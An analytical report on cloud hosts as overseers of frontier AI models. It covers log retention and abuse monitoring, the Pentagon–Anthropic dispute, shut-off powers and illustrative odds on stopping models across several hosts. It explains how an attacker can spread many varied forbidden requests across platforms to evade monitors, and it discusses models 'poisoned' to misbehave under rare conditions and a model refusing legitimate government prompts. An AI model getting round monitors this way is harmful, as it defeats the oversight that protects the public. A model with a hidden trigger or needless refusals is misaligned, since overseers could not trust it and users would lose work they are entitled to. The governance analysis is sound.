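| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | All traffic for 30 days with Fable and Mythos models; otherwise it depends on the feature and the customer's settings | Whatever it keeps, with limits on human access |
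| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | A sample of prompts and answers, if automated checks find signs of abuse | No prompts or answers |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Much the same as on Anthropic's own API | Whatever it keeps, with limits on human access |
| OpenAI's commercial models in Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | No prompts or answers |
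| Claude Fable in Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | All traffic, for up to 30 days | No prompts or answers |
| Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra on Google's platform | Google, with automated tools from the labs | All traffic, for up to 30 days | At least what its tools detect; the companies' accounts differ on the rest |

OpenAI keeps logs on its own API by default to enforce its usage policies. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw that exemption for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read content that classifiers flag.

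Microsoft monitors the use of OpenAI's models on Azure for abuse. Software filters each request as it arrives and looks for repeated signs of abuse. Other AI models usually review suspicious samples first, and authorised Microsoft employees read some of them. If a customer has permission for "modified abuse monitoring", Microsoft does not store samples of its requests or have employees review them, but the automated checks still apply.

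AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets different rules for different labs' models on the same platform. Amazon keeps only flagged traffic from OpenAI's commercial models. It keeps all traffic from Claude Fable, and its staff may read the part that classifiers flag. AWS keeps nothing for review from an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the customer's settings.

Anthropic is responsible for the stricter treatment of Claude Fable. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Any one of them might look harmless or like an ordinary refusal. A monitor can't detect the pattern if each request is deleted after it is answered.

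Anthropic applies its 30-day rule to Fable and Mythos models on every platform that offers them, but it leaves some of the monitoring and enforcement to Amazon and Google. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, whoever runs the service handles the stored data. That is Amazon in Bedrock and Anthropic in Microsoft Foundry, while Google's platform has one option run by Google and one run by Anthropic. If an attacker spread those hundreds of requests evenly over Bedrock, Google's platform and Anthropic's own API, each would hold about a third of the evidence, and nobody would see the whole pattern unless the companies shared their records.

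AWS once required customers of certain models to let Bedrock share their data with the model's maker. Some customers objected to this when Claude Fable 5 arrived in June 2026. InfoQ (2026) quotes one who held health data and had the legally required privacy contract with AWS, but not with Anthropic. AWS now calls the sharing mode "legacy" and shares nothing with the labs. AWS itself reviews the content instead. Whatever the reason for the change, it left the labs with less information about how people use their models.

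The position on Google's platform is less clear. Google Cloud tells customers that they must allow it to share Claude Fable 5 data with Anthropic, whereas Anthropic tells them that the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools scan the logs within Google's cloud, or one page may be out of date. Customers can't tell which explanation is right from the documentation.

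Google also keeps fuller logs for its rivals' most advanced models than for most of its own. For most Google models, it logs prompts only after a classifier detects something suspicious, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google promises not to train its models on any of these logs, but it still holds up to a month of the prompts its customers sent to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

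### Monitoring without reading

Customers have objected to all this storage, and both labs have responded with systems that let software search the content for patterns without people seeing it.

OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls, and automated systems search them for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Its staff can't read the content even after an alert, but they can use the alert to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer that appeals can choose to send the evidence.

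Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which the company planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software checks a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. More than 100 companies, including several of the largest US banks, helped design the system.

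These systems should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's password or an AI agent has misbehaved inside the bank's network, because the bank wants to know. They are weaker when the customer is misusing the model, because the customer is then investigating itself. Anthropic limits this danger by choosing which organisations are eligible. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that customers who use Fable models without any storage in the meantime remain subject to the company's real-time filters, and that the company can withdraw the arrangement.

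The cloud provider may own the disks that hold the logs, but it can't read them without the keys. Large companies in regulated industries, which probably account for much of the business use of these models, are moving towards arrangements in which neither the provider nor the lab can read their prompts.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The obvious objection to using hosts as overseers is that they would have to spy on their customers. A lab's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and its host may well sell a competing model. Heim and colleagues concede that some readings from inside the machines, even though they contain none of the lab's data, could expose details of what it is computing. Governments might also misuse the information. Their paper notes that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000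 accounts.

Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme needs very little information beyond what hosts already collect for billing and maintenance. It would cover only the few companies that use compute at frontier scale, and privacy laws such as the EU's protect data about people much more strictly than data about companies. A host could keep detailed records to itself and report only when it had good reason to suspect a violation. If a regulator needed to know more, confidential computing might one day let the lab prove a single fact without revealing anything else.

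This is a fairly good answer for training, where the customer is a large company and the host counts chips. It addresses concerns about trade secrets less well than concerns about personal privacy, because less strict legal protection for companies' data does not reassure a lab whose cloud provider is also its competitor.

The reply also doesn't apply to models in use. Nobody can tell from counting chips whether someone is using a model to plan a cyberattack. Detecting that requires examining the content or trusting software to do it, and the content may include patients' records in a hospital's prompts.

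### When exclusivity adds visibility

A cloud provider with an exclusive supply contract can count all the compute that a lab rents. While Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier, it could in principle have added up all the compute OpenAI rented, which no single provider can do now. But the contract gave that information to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and not to any regulator.

Heim and colleagues think a host is less trustworthy when it and the lab are the same firm or close partners, because both profit from rapid progress and have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They recommend additional outside scrutiny, suggest protection for whistleblowers, and would even consider using competition law to limit the closest partnerships. An exclusive host is likely to have the most complete records but also the least reason to disclose anything awkward in them.

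Exclusive selling, by contrast, leaves only one cloud company monitoring a model's use. Microsoft had that role while Azure was the only cloud that sold access to OpenAI's models. Today Microsoft, Amazon and Google each monitor use under different rules, and a customer with bad intentions can look for the most lenient of them, which is a real loss for oversight. However, if Azure's monitoring worked then roughly as it does now, Microsoft reviewed only the customers who came through Azure and OpenAI reviewed those who came to it directly, so neither company would have seen all use of the models.

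A lab can also get a unified view of requests without an exclusive seller by running the service itself on every cloud. Anthropic already runs its own service in Microsoft Foundry and on Claude Platform on AWS. If it did so everywhere, it could compare requests from all its channels, at least for customers whose data it was allowed to keep. The lab would then be the best-informed party, which is less appealing to people who want an independent check than to those who trust labs to police their own products.

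A regulator sees nothing under any of these contracts unless the law requires the lab or the host to report to it. If the law does, an exclusive deal saves the regulator only a little work. With two hosts, it has to collect two records of 6 × 10^25 operations each, confirm that they belong to the same training run and add them together.

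## Who can restrict or shut off a frontier model, and what happened when someone tried?

A host can disconnect the machines running a model even if it can't read any prompts, but the best-documented shut-offs so far have happened in other ways. Anthropic has cut off customers, Microsoft has cut off a military unit, and in 2026 the US government stopped using Anthropic's models and told every company that supplies the military to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. The large cloud providers did not cut all ties with Anthropic. No exclusive contract decided any of these disputes, although one could have changed the outcome of the dispute over military suppliers.

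### What a shut-off requires

Shutting off a model requires technical access, meaning the ability to stop the machines that run it or reject a customer's requests. A contractual right lets a company use that access without breaching its contract. A statute or court order can give someone legal authority to demand a shut-off regardless of what the contracts say. A company may still be unwilling to end a service because doing so usually reduces its revenue.

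A single party rarely meets all four conditions. A host with access but no contractual right can stop a model, but could then face a claim for damages. A government with legal authority but no access has to order a lab or a host to act, and the recipient may challenge the order in court. This is true even where a statute provides for withdrawing a model, as the EU's AI Act does.

| | Technical access | Contractual right | Legal authority | What affects willingness |
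|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Full on its own service, less on other companies' platforms, none over a copy in a sealed network | Its usage policy and its agreements with clouds | None | Lost sales, reputation, its own safety commitments |
| Host | Can disconnect power, networks or accounts | Depends on hosting contracts, most of them unpublished | None | Rent, any shares it owns in the lab, any rival models it sells |
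| Customer | Can stop only its own use | Can usually leave, but may owe minimum payments | None, unless the customer is a government | The cost of replacing the model |
| State | None, except on machines it runs | The same as any other customer's | Statutes and court orders | Politics, and how much it needs the model |

Restrictions that stop short of a shut-off also depend on access. If a lab trains a model to refuse certain requests, every copy will tend to refuse them, wherever it runs. But a filter works only where somebody operates it. A usage policy is just a promise by the customer, and a lab that can't see the prompts can't check whether the customer keeps it.

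### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 the military has used special versions called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute that followed. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

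In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He also thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

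On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Both threats rested on a claim of legal authority. Amodei replied that they contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

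Anthropic refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Civilian agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to it. The Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove it, presumably because contractors had built Claude into working systems. It also cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic, and OpenAI then agreed to supply the military, according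 to the Associated Press report *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (WJXT, 2026).

The government, as the customer, had the power to stop Claude on its own systems, and that power worked quickly. In court, the parties argued mostly about whether Anthropic had a similar power.

### Did Anthropic have a kill switch?

Emil Michael, the under secretary then negotiating with Anthropic, made the Pentagon's written case in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the military's use of Claude or shut it off.

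Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, gave sworn evidence that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed copy of its model after supplying it to the Pentagon or a contractor, and the government did not rebut this. Anthropic also can't see what users ask the model. The weights do not change by themselves, so an update means training a new model and replacing the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

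Anthropic had a contractual right but no technical access, so it could neither detect nor prevent the two uses it had prohibited. If the military had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a contractor.

A week after his first declaration, Michael filed another that left out the risk of a shut-off and discussed only the risk from future updates. Government lawyers later told the court that the Pentagon's "true concern" was not real-time access but the possibility that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, trained to behave in ways the military didn't expect.

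This is a better argument, because the effects of a lab's training choices stay in the model's weights wherever it runs, including on a classified network. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into a harmless example when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Testing should catch refusals this obvious, but it is less likely to catch a model that behaves normally until some rare situation arises. That is true of every lab's models, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

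The evidence that Anthropic would have been willing to use a kill switch, if it had had one, is weak. The government's lawyers described this issue as one of trust. Michael complained that Anthropic had taken the dispute to the press and that its leaders had suggested the military could call them in real time to request an exception to a prohibited use. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad, which press reports that Anthropic gave the court identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it. He had also offered to keep Claude available for as long as a handover to another supplier required.

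Some supporters of the Pentagon think the supplier's intentions don't matter. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty as soon as it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who might have to call a company for permission does have a problem, even if the company means well. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so.

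### How the clouds responded

Hegseth's order to military suppliers could have hurt Anthropic much more than losing the government's own business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply the Pentagon and sell access to Claude. If they had obeyed his announcement literally, Anthropic would have lost its main cloud providers and its largest resellers at once.

The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. Amodei said it covered Claude only where customers used it as a direct part of their military contracts. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that Microsoft kept Claude in its office software, GitHub and Foundry, Google kept it on its Vertex AI platform, and Amazon kept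 it in Bedrock and its government cloud. All three excluded Pentagon work.

Amazon helped its Pentagon customers move from Claude to other models on AWS, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*. Amazon probably lost little by this, since those customers kept using AWS. A cloud company that sells many labs' models loses far less by dropping one of them for a particular customer than Microsoft would have lost by dropping OpenAI in 2023. Some customers were also well prepared. The arms maker Lockheed Martin said it would look for other suppliers and expected "minimal impacts", because it did not depend on any single one.

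The government has since conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic. But companies had to decide what to do months before it did. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. An order with no legal basis can still lead companies to stop using a model if they can't risk offending the government.

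### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
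| Interim ruling | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly refusing a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

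Lin thought the security argument was a pretext. Michael wrote his risk assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating. Government agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin noted, however, that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

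The Washington judges had earlier weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their September ruling depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the opinion, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". When Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote kill switch, the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the military can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

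Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberately deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The majority's definition could also apply to almost any lab that turns down a term the Pentagon considers essential, because every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests.

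The rulings formally concern different designations, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own and its contractors' military systems, while other agencies may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November.

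Anthropic had better opportunities to appeal than most companies that lose a supplier or a customer. It won its first favourable ruling 17 days after suing, and the Pentagon had to disclose its reasons. But the Pentagon didn't send its supporting material for the surviving designation until 19 March, about two weeks after the exclusion took effect, and in June it rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider. The D.C. Circuit accepted that order of events because of the need to act quickly.

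### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic leased the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the Grok AI models. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

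Musk said publicly that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Hosts rarely claim so directly that they could shut off a frontier lab on safety grounds. It is doubtful that the contract gives SpaceX that right. Outsiders can't check the wording, and Musk may have been describing what he would do rather than what the contract allows.

The length of the lease is also unclear. A securities filing gives a term running to May 2029, but Musk described a 180-day commitment followed by 90 days' notice. Both could be correct if the filing gives the latest end date and Musk gave the earliest. On his account, the lease could end after about nine months, early in 2027, whereas the filing's date suggests three years of secure supply. The difference matters a great deal to a lab planning its next training run.

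The companies have since enlarged the deal several times. The original covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026). SpaceX was due to deliver the rest of the capacity by December, which would bring the monthly fee to about $3.1 billion. In November, after news that Anthropic might stop renting some time after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back, but he expected the opposite. If Anthropic can leave in 2027, the end date in the filing limits how long the deal can run but doesn't commit Anthropic to renting until then.

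SpaceX clearly has technical access, but it probably knows little about how people use Claude. To decide that Claude had harmed humanity, Musk would have to rely on the news or on information from Anthropic. He would also be judging a competitor. When SpaceX first disclosed the lease, it said the terms left room to move capacity back to its own AI business. It could easily reclaim the chips for that more ordinary reason and say it was protecting humanity.

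SpaceX also has a financial reason not to cut Anthropic off. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX earns more than half its income from these rentals. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic alone would pay about $37 billion a year. SpaceX could use the chips for Grok or rent them to another company, but replacing a tenant of that size would take time.

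A sudden disconnection would harm Anthropic's business but not end it. SpaceX accounts for about 13 percent of the compute and infrastructure spending Anthropic had committed to by early November. Its share of the machines in use today is probably higher, because much of the other capacity doesn't exist yet. Claude would still run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's machines, so the shut-off would reduce Anthropic's computing capacity but wouldn't take a dangerous model out of use. Anthropic could sue for breach of contract, but nobody outside the companies could review whether Musk's safety concern was genuine.

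### When companies cut off their own customers

A company that runs a service can close a customer's account in minutes, and its standard terms usually allow this. The table lists the best-known examples from 2025.

| Customer | Who cut it off | How fast | Reason given | What the customer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, a maker of coding software | Anthropic, in June | Less than five days' notice | A rival was expected to buy it, and compute was scarce | Buy some Claude capacity from other hosts |
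| OpenAI | Anthropic, in August | Notice period not public | Its engineers had broken the terms on building competing products | Keep access for safety tests and comparisons |
| Companies under Chinese control | Anthropic, in September | A general rule for all such customers | National security | Use another lab's models |
| Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit | Microsoft, in September | About seven weeks after a press report | Microsoft's terms ban mass surveillance of civilians | Move its data to another cloud |

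Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after press reports said that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf lost access because of who might own it, not because it had broken a rule or posed a danger to the public. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored access in July.

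OpenAI's staff had been using Claude's coding tools, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is normal in the industry, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic may have been right about the breach, but the rule protected its own business, and Anthropic itself decided whether OpenAI had broken it.

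The rule on Chinese control has a clearer public purpose. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused service to companies that are more than 50 percent owned by firms based in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force them to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve rival models. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, so a lab will sometimes give up a lot of money to restrict its model. Enforcing a rule like this requires knowing who owns each customer. Where a cloud company manages the accounts, as Amazon does in Bedrock, the cloud company probably has to check.

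Microsoft's decision about Unit 8200 is the clearest example of a large cloud company acting against a military customer, although it concerned cloud storage and AI services rather than one frontier model. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's services. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content. Its promise not to look inside customers' accounts is probably one reason journalists discovered the misuse before it did. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre soon after the article appeared and planned to use AWS.

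These customers could negotiate, sue over their contracts or complain in public, but they had no independent body to appeal to. The constitutional rights that helped Anthropic against the Pentagon bind only the government, so a lab cut off by its host, or a customer cut off by a lab, has to rely on its contract.

### Where exclusivity would have mattered

None of the companies and agencies in these disputes depended on an exclusive supplier of compute. An exclusive contract would probably have mattered most when Hegseth ordered military suppliers to drop Anthropic. If he had issued the same order against OpenAI in 2023, OpenAI's survival would have depended on how lawyers at Microsoft, its exclusive cloud provider, interpreted it. Microsoft had strong reason to protect its investment, but it also had large government contracts to lose. In 2026, Anthropic could have survived, at least for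 a while, if any one of its cloud providers had dropped it out of caution.

Having several hosts gave Anthropic only limited protection, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft could all lose business from the same government. SpaceX, its newer host, is also a major military contractor. Even if a lab has no exclusive compute deal, a government can put pressure on it by threatening all of its suppliers, as long as the few companies large enough to host a frontier model also want to sell to the state.

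Exclusive selling would have changed how Anthropic's and Microsoft's cut-offs affected their customers. Windsurf could still buy some access to Claude because other companies also hosted it. If Anthropic had been the only seller, Windsurf would have lost all access. Exclusivity would help a lab exclude a criminal, but it would be just as useful to a lab that wanted to hurt a competitor.

A customer completely cut off from one lab's models can still use another's. Chinese-owned companies can turn to the best Chinese models, which are only some months behind the American ones. Unit 8200 needed storage and computing power, which several clouds sell. All the other suppliers would also have to refuse to serve a determined customer to keep it from the technology altogether, and an exclusive contract between one lab and one cloud does not oblige them to.

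## Do fewer hosts make oversight more reliable?

The main safety argument for concentrated compute is that a determined customer loses access to a technology only if every supplier refuses, so oversight should be easier with fewer suppliers. This is partly right, since one host is easier to instruct than five and one security team is easier to inspect. But the advantage depends on a sole host being about as willing to act as several hosts would be, and the history of Microsoft and OpenAI gives some reason to doubt that. About half of the compute at the five largest labs also has no outside host.

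### The case for concentration

Governments learn most of what they know about frontier AI from the labs. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, identifies this as a weakness, noting that labs have growing reasons to obscure their results and that neither the 2023 US executive order nor the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, had produced practical checks such as random inspections. A host gives the regulator a second source of information, and a regulator that supervises only a few hosts can get to know each one well.

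Governments already use private companies for oversight. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board. Cloud providers have to detect and report images of child abuse, and data protection law governs how they store personal information. A company like Amazon therefore already employs the lawyers, auditors and security staff that AI oversight would require, while a small data-centre firm would have to hire them.

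Using fewer hosts also limits how many organisations hold a model's weights. When Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud host, only a few Microsoft teams had access to the weights, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Lokmat Times. A second host would have needed its own trusted staff, and its buildings and network would have given thieves more places to attack.

The case for fewer hosts is strongest in an emergency. Heim and colleagues mention that a host might have to disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. If one company ran every copy, a regulator could make one phone call and soon know whether the shutdown had worked. With five hosts, the regulator would first have to find out which of them were running the model.

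An exclusive contract reduces the number of companies that must act to stop one lab's model. A concentrated market instead reduces the number of companies a regulator must supervise across all labs, but each lab may still use all of those companies, as Anthropic does.

### Stopping, theft and staying online

A small calculation shows how much the number of hosts could matter. All the figures in it are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that *n* hosts run the same model and act independently:

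- Each stops the model when told to with probability *s* = 0.95, so all of them stop with probability *s*^*n*.
- Each loses a copy of the weights to a thief in a given year with probability *q* = 0.02, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.
- Each is working at any given moment with probability *a* = 0.99, so the chance that at least one is serving customers is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*.

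| Hosts | All stop when told | At least one copy stolen in a year | At least one is serving | Time per year with no service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2% | 99% | 88 hours |
| 2 | 90% | 4% | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| 3 | 86% | 6% | 99.9999% | 32 seconds |
| 5 | 77% | 10% | Almost 100% | Under a second |

Extra hosts improve availability but weaken a shut-off, because a customer who loses service from one host can move to another, whether that host broke down or cut the customer off on purpose.

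A single host does better in the theft column, but it would still run many copies of a model. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Roughly half of its compute that year went to running models. If a copy needs a few dozen chips, as Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of copies. An exclusive contract would put them all behind one company's security without reducing their number. That helps if the company is good at security. To match a single host's 2 percent risk, three hosts would each have to reduce their own to about 0.7 percent.

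The shut-off column counts any surviving copy as a failure. That test makes sense for a worm-like system, or for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because one copy may be enough to cause harm. For a danger that grows with volume, such as mass-produced fraud, the amount of service that stops matters more. On average, 95 percent of the service stops, however many hosts share the work. Having more hosts also makes it less likely that nothing stops. The chance of that is 1 in 20 with one host but 1 in 8,000 with three, because all three would have to fail.

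The case for a sole host therefore rests on dangers that even a single running copy of a model would pose. AI safety researchers probably worry about these dangers most, but shutting the model off at its sole host would not prevent them if someone had stolen a copy or a comparable model were running elsewhere.

### When hosts fail together, or the lab has its own switch

Hosts are unlikely to be fully independent. When the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to drop Anthropic in 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft responded in much the same way, since they had similar business at stake and the same order to interpret. Thefts at different hosts could also have a common cause, such as a flaw in software that the lab installs at every host.

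The next table keeps the same illustrative figures and three hosts, but varies how the hosts fail. "Half shared" means that all three succeed or fail together half the time, and independently the other half. The last row adds a switch, assumed to work nine times out of ten, that lets the lab revoke access everywhere at once.

| Three hosts | All stop when told | At least one copy stolen in a year | Time per year with no service |
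|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 86% | 6% | 32 seconds |
| Half shared | 90% | 4% | 44 hours |
| Entirely shared | 95% | 2% | 88 hours |
| Independent failures, plus the lab's switch | 98.6% | 6% | 32 seconds |

If failures are entirely shared, three hosts behave like one. In the half-shared case, a lab loses half of the gain in availability and would have nearly two days of downtime instead of the half minute it expected. The effect on shut-off and theft is only a few percentage points. A lab that spreads its work over three clouds with a common weakness therefore loses much of the benefit of using several hosts but still has much of the extra trouble.

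The lab's switch matters more than the number of hosts. With it, a single host would give a 99.5 percent chance of a complete shut-off, so adding two more hosts lowers that chance by less than one percentage point, rather than the nine points it would without the switch. To have such a switch, the lab must run the serving software or at least issue the credentials that the software checks, but it doesn't need an exclusive contract. Anthropic has this control on Claude Platform on AWS but not on Bedrock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may lack operational control over the compute that cloud companies use to serve its models.

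A switch held by the lab doesn't help if the lab itself refuses to stop. The regulator then has to rely on the hosts, and the figures in the first row apply again. Thieves who have copied the weights can also ignore the switch.

Running a model could also require several parties' consent. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim and colleagues describe a shared "start switch" that works only when several parties have signed cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. They call the idea speculative. Adding parties to such a system would strengthen control. If each of three parties independently blocks a dangerous run 95 percent of the time, at least one will block it 99.99 percent of the time. Mistaken vetoes would also become more common. If each party wrongly refuses 2 percent of safe runs, about 6 percent of safe runs would be blocked.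 A shut-off becomes weaker when more companies can run the model without anyone else's permission.

### The host's mixed motives

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that every host is equally willing to stop. A host may have invested in the lab while also renting it chips, selling its models and competing with it.

Google supplies its own AI chips, called TPUs, to Anthropic and is also an investor in the company, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) notes. It sells Claude alongside its own Gemini models. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites where a company called Fluidstack will lease new data centres for Anthropic's use. Lenders have put up about $15.2 billion to build them, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack can't pay the rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google could pay the missing rent and take over the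 lease.

Suppose Google discovered that a new Claude model was dangerous. As an investor and landlord, Google would lose money if Anthropic had to withdraw the model, and a long interruption might leave it paying for Anthropic's buildings. As a competitor, it would gain customers for Gemini and might end up with a data centre for its own use. Google wouldn't be neutral just because these interests conflict. Whether Google reported a danger or stayed silent, a regulator would find it hard to tell if that choice reflected the evidence or the state of the AI market.

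Supporters of host-based oversight can reply that banks also profit from the customers they report, yet the law requires them to report and fines them if they fail. The law could do the same for hosts, and this is a reasonable answer for a cloud with many AI customers. But a bank can usually close one suspicious account with little loss, whereas OpenAI alone accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders in early 2026. A fine would have to be very large to outweigh the loss of such a customer.

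Revenue from selling models can matter even more to the host than to the lab. Before 2026, according to Epoch AI's documentation, OpenAI counted only 20 percent of the revenue from its models on outside platforms as its own, and did not pay for the compute. Microsoft presumably kept most of the rest, from which it had to pay for the machines. If OpenAI's models had been stopped on Azure, Microsoft would therefore have lost more revenue than OpenAI.

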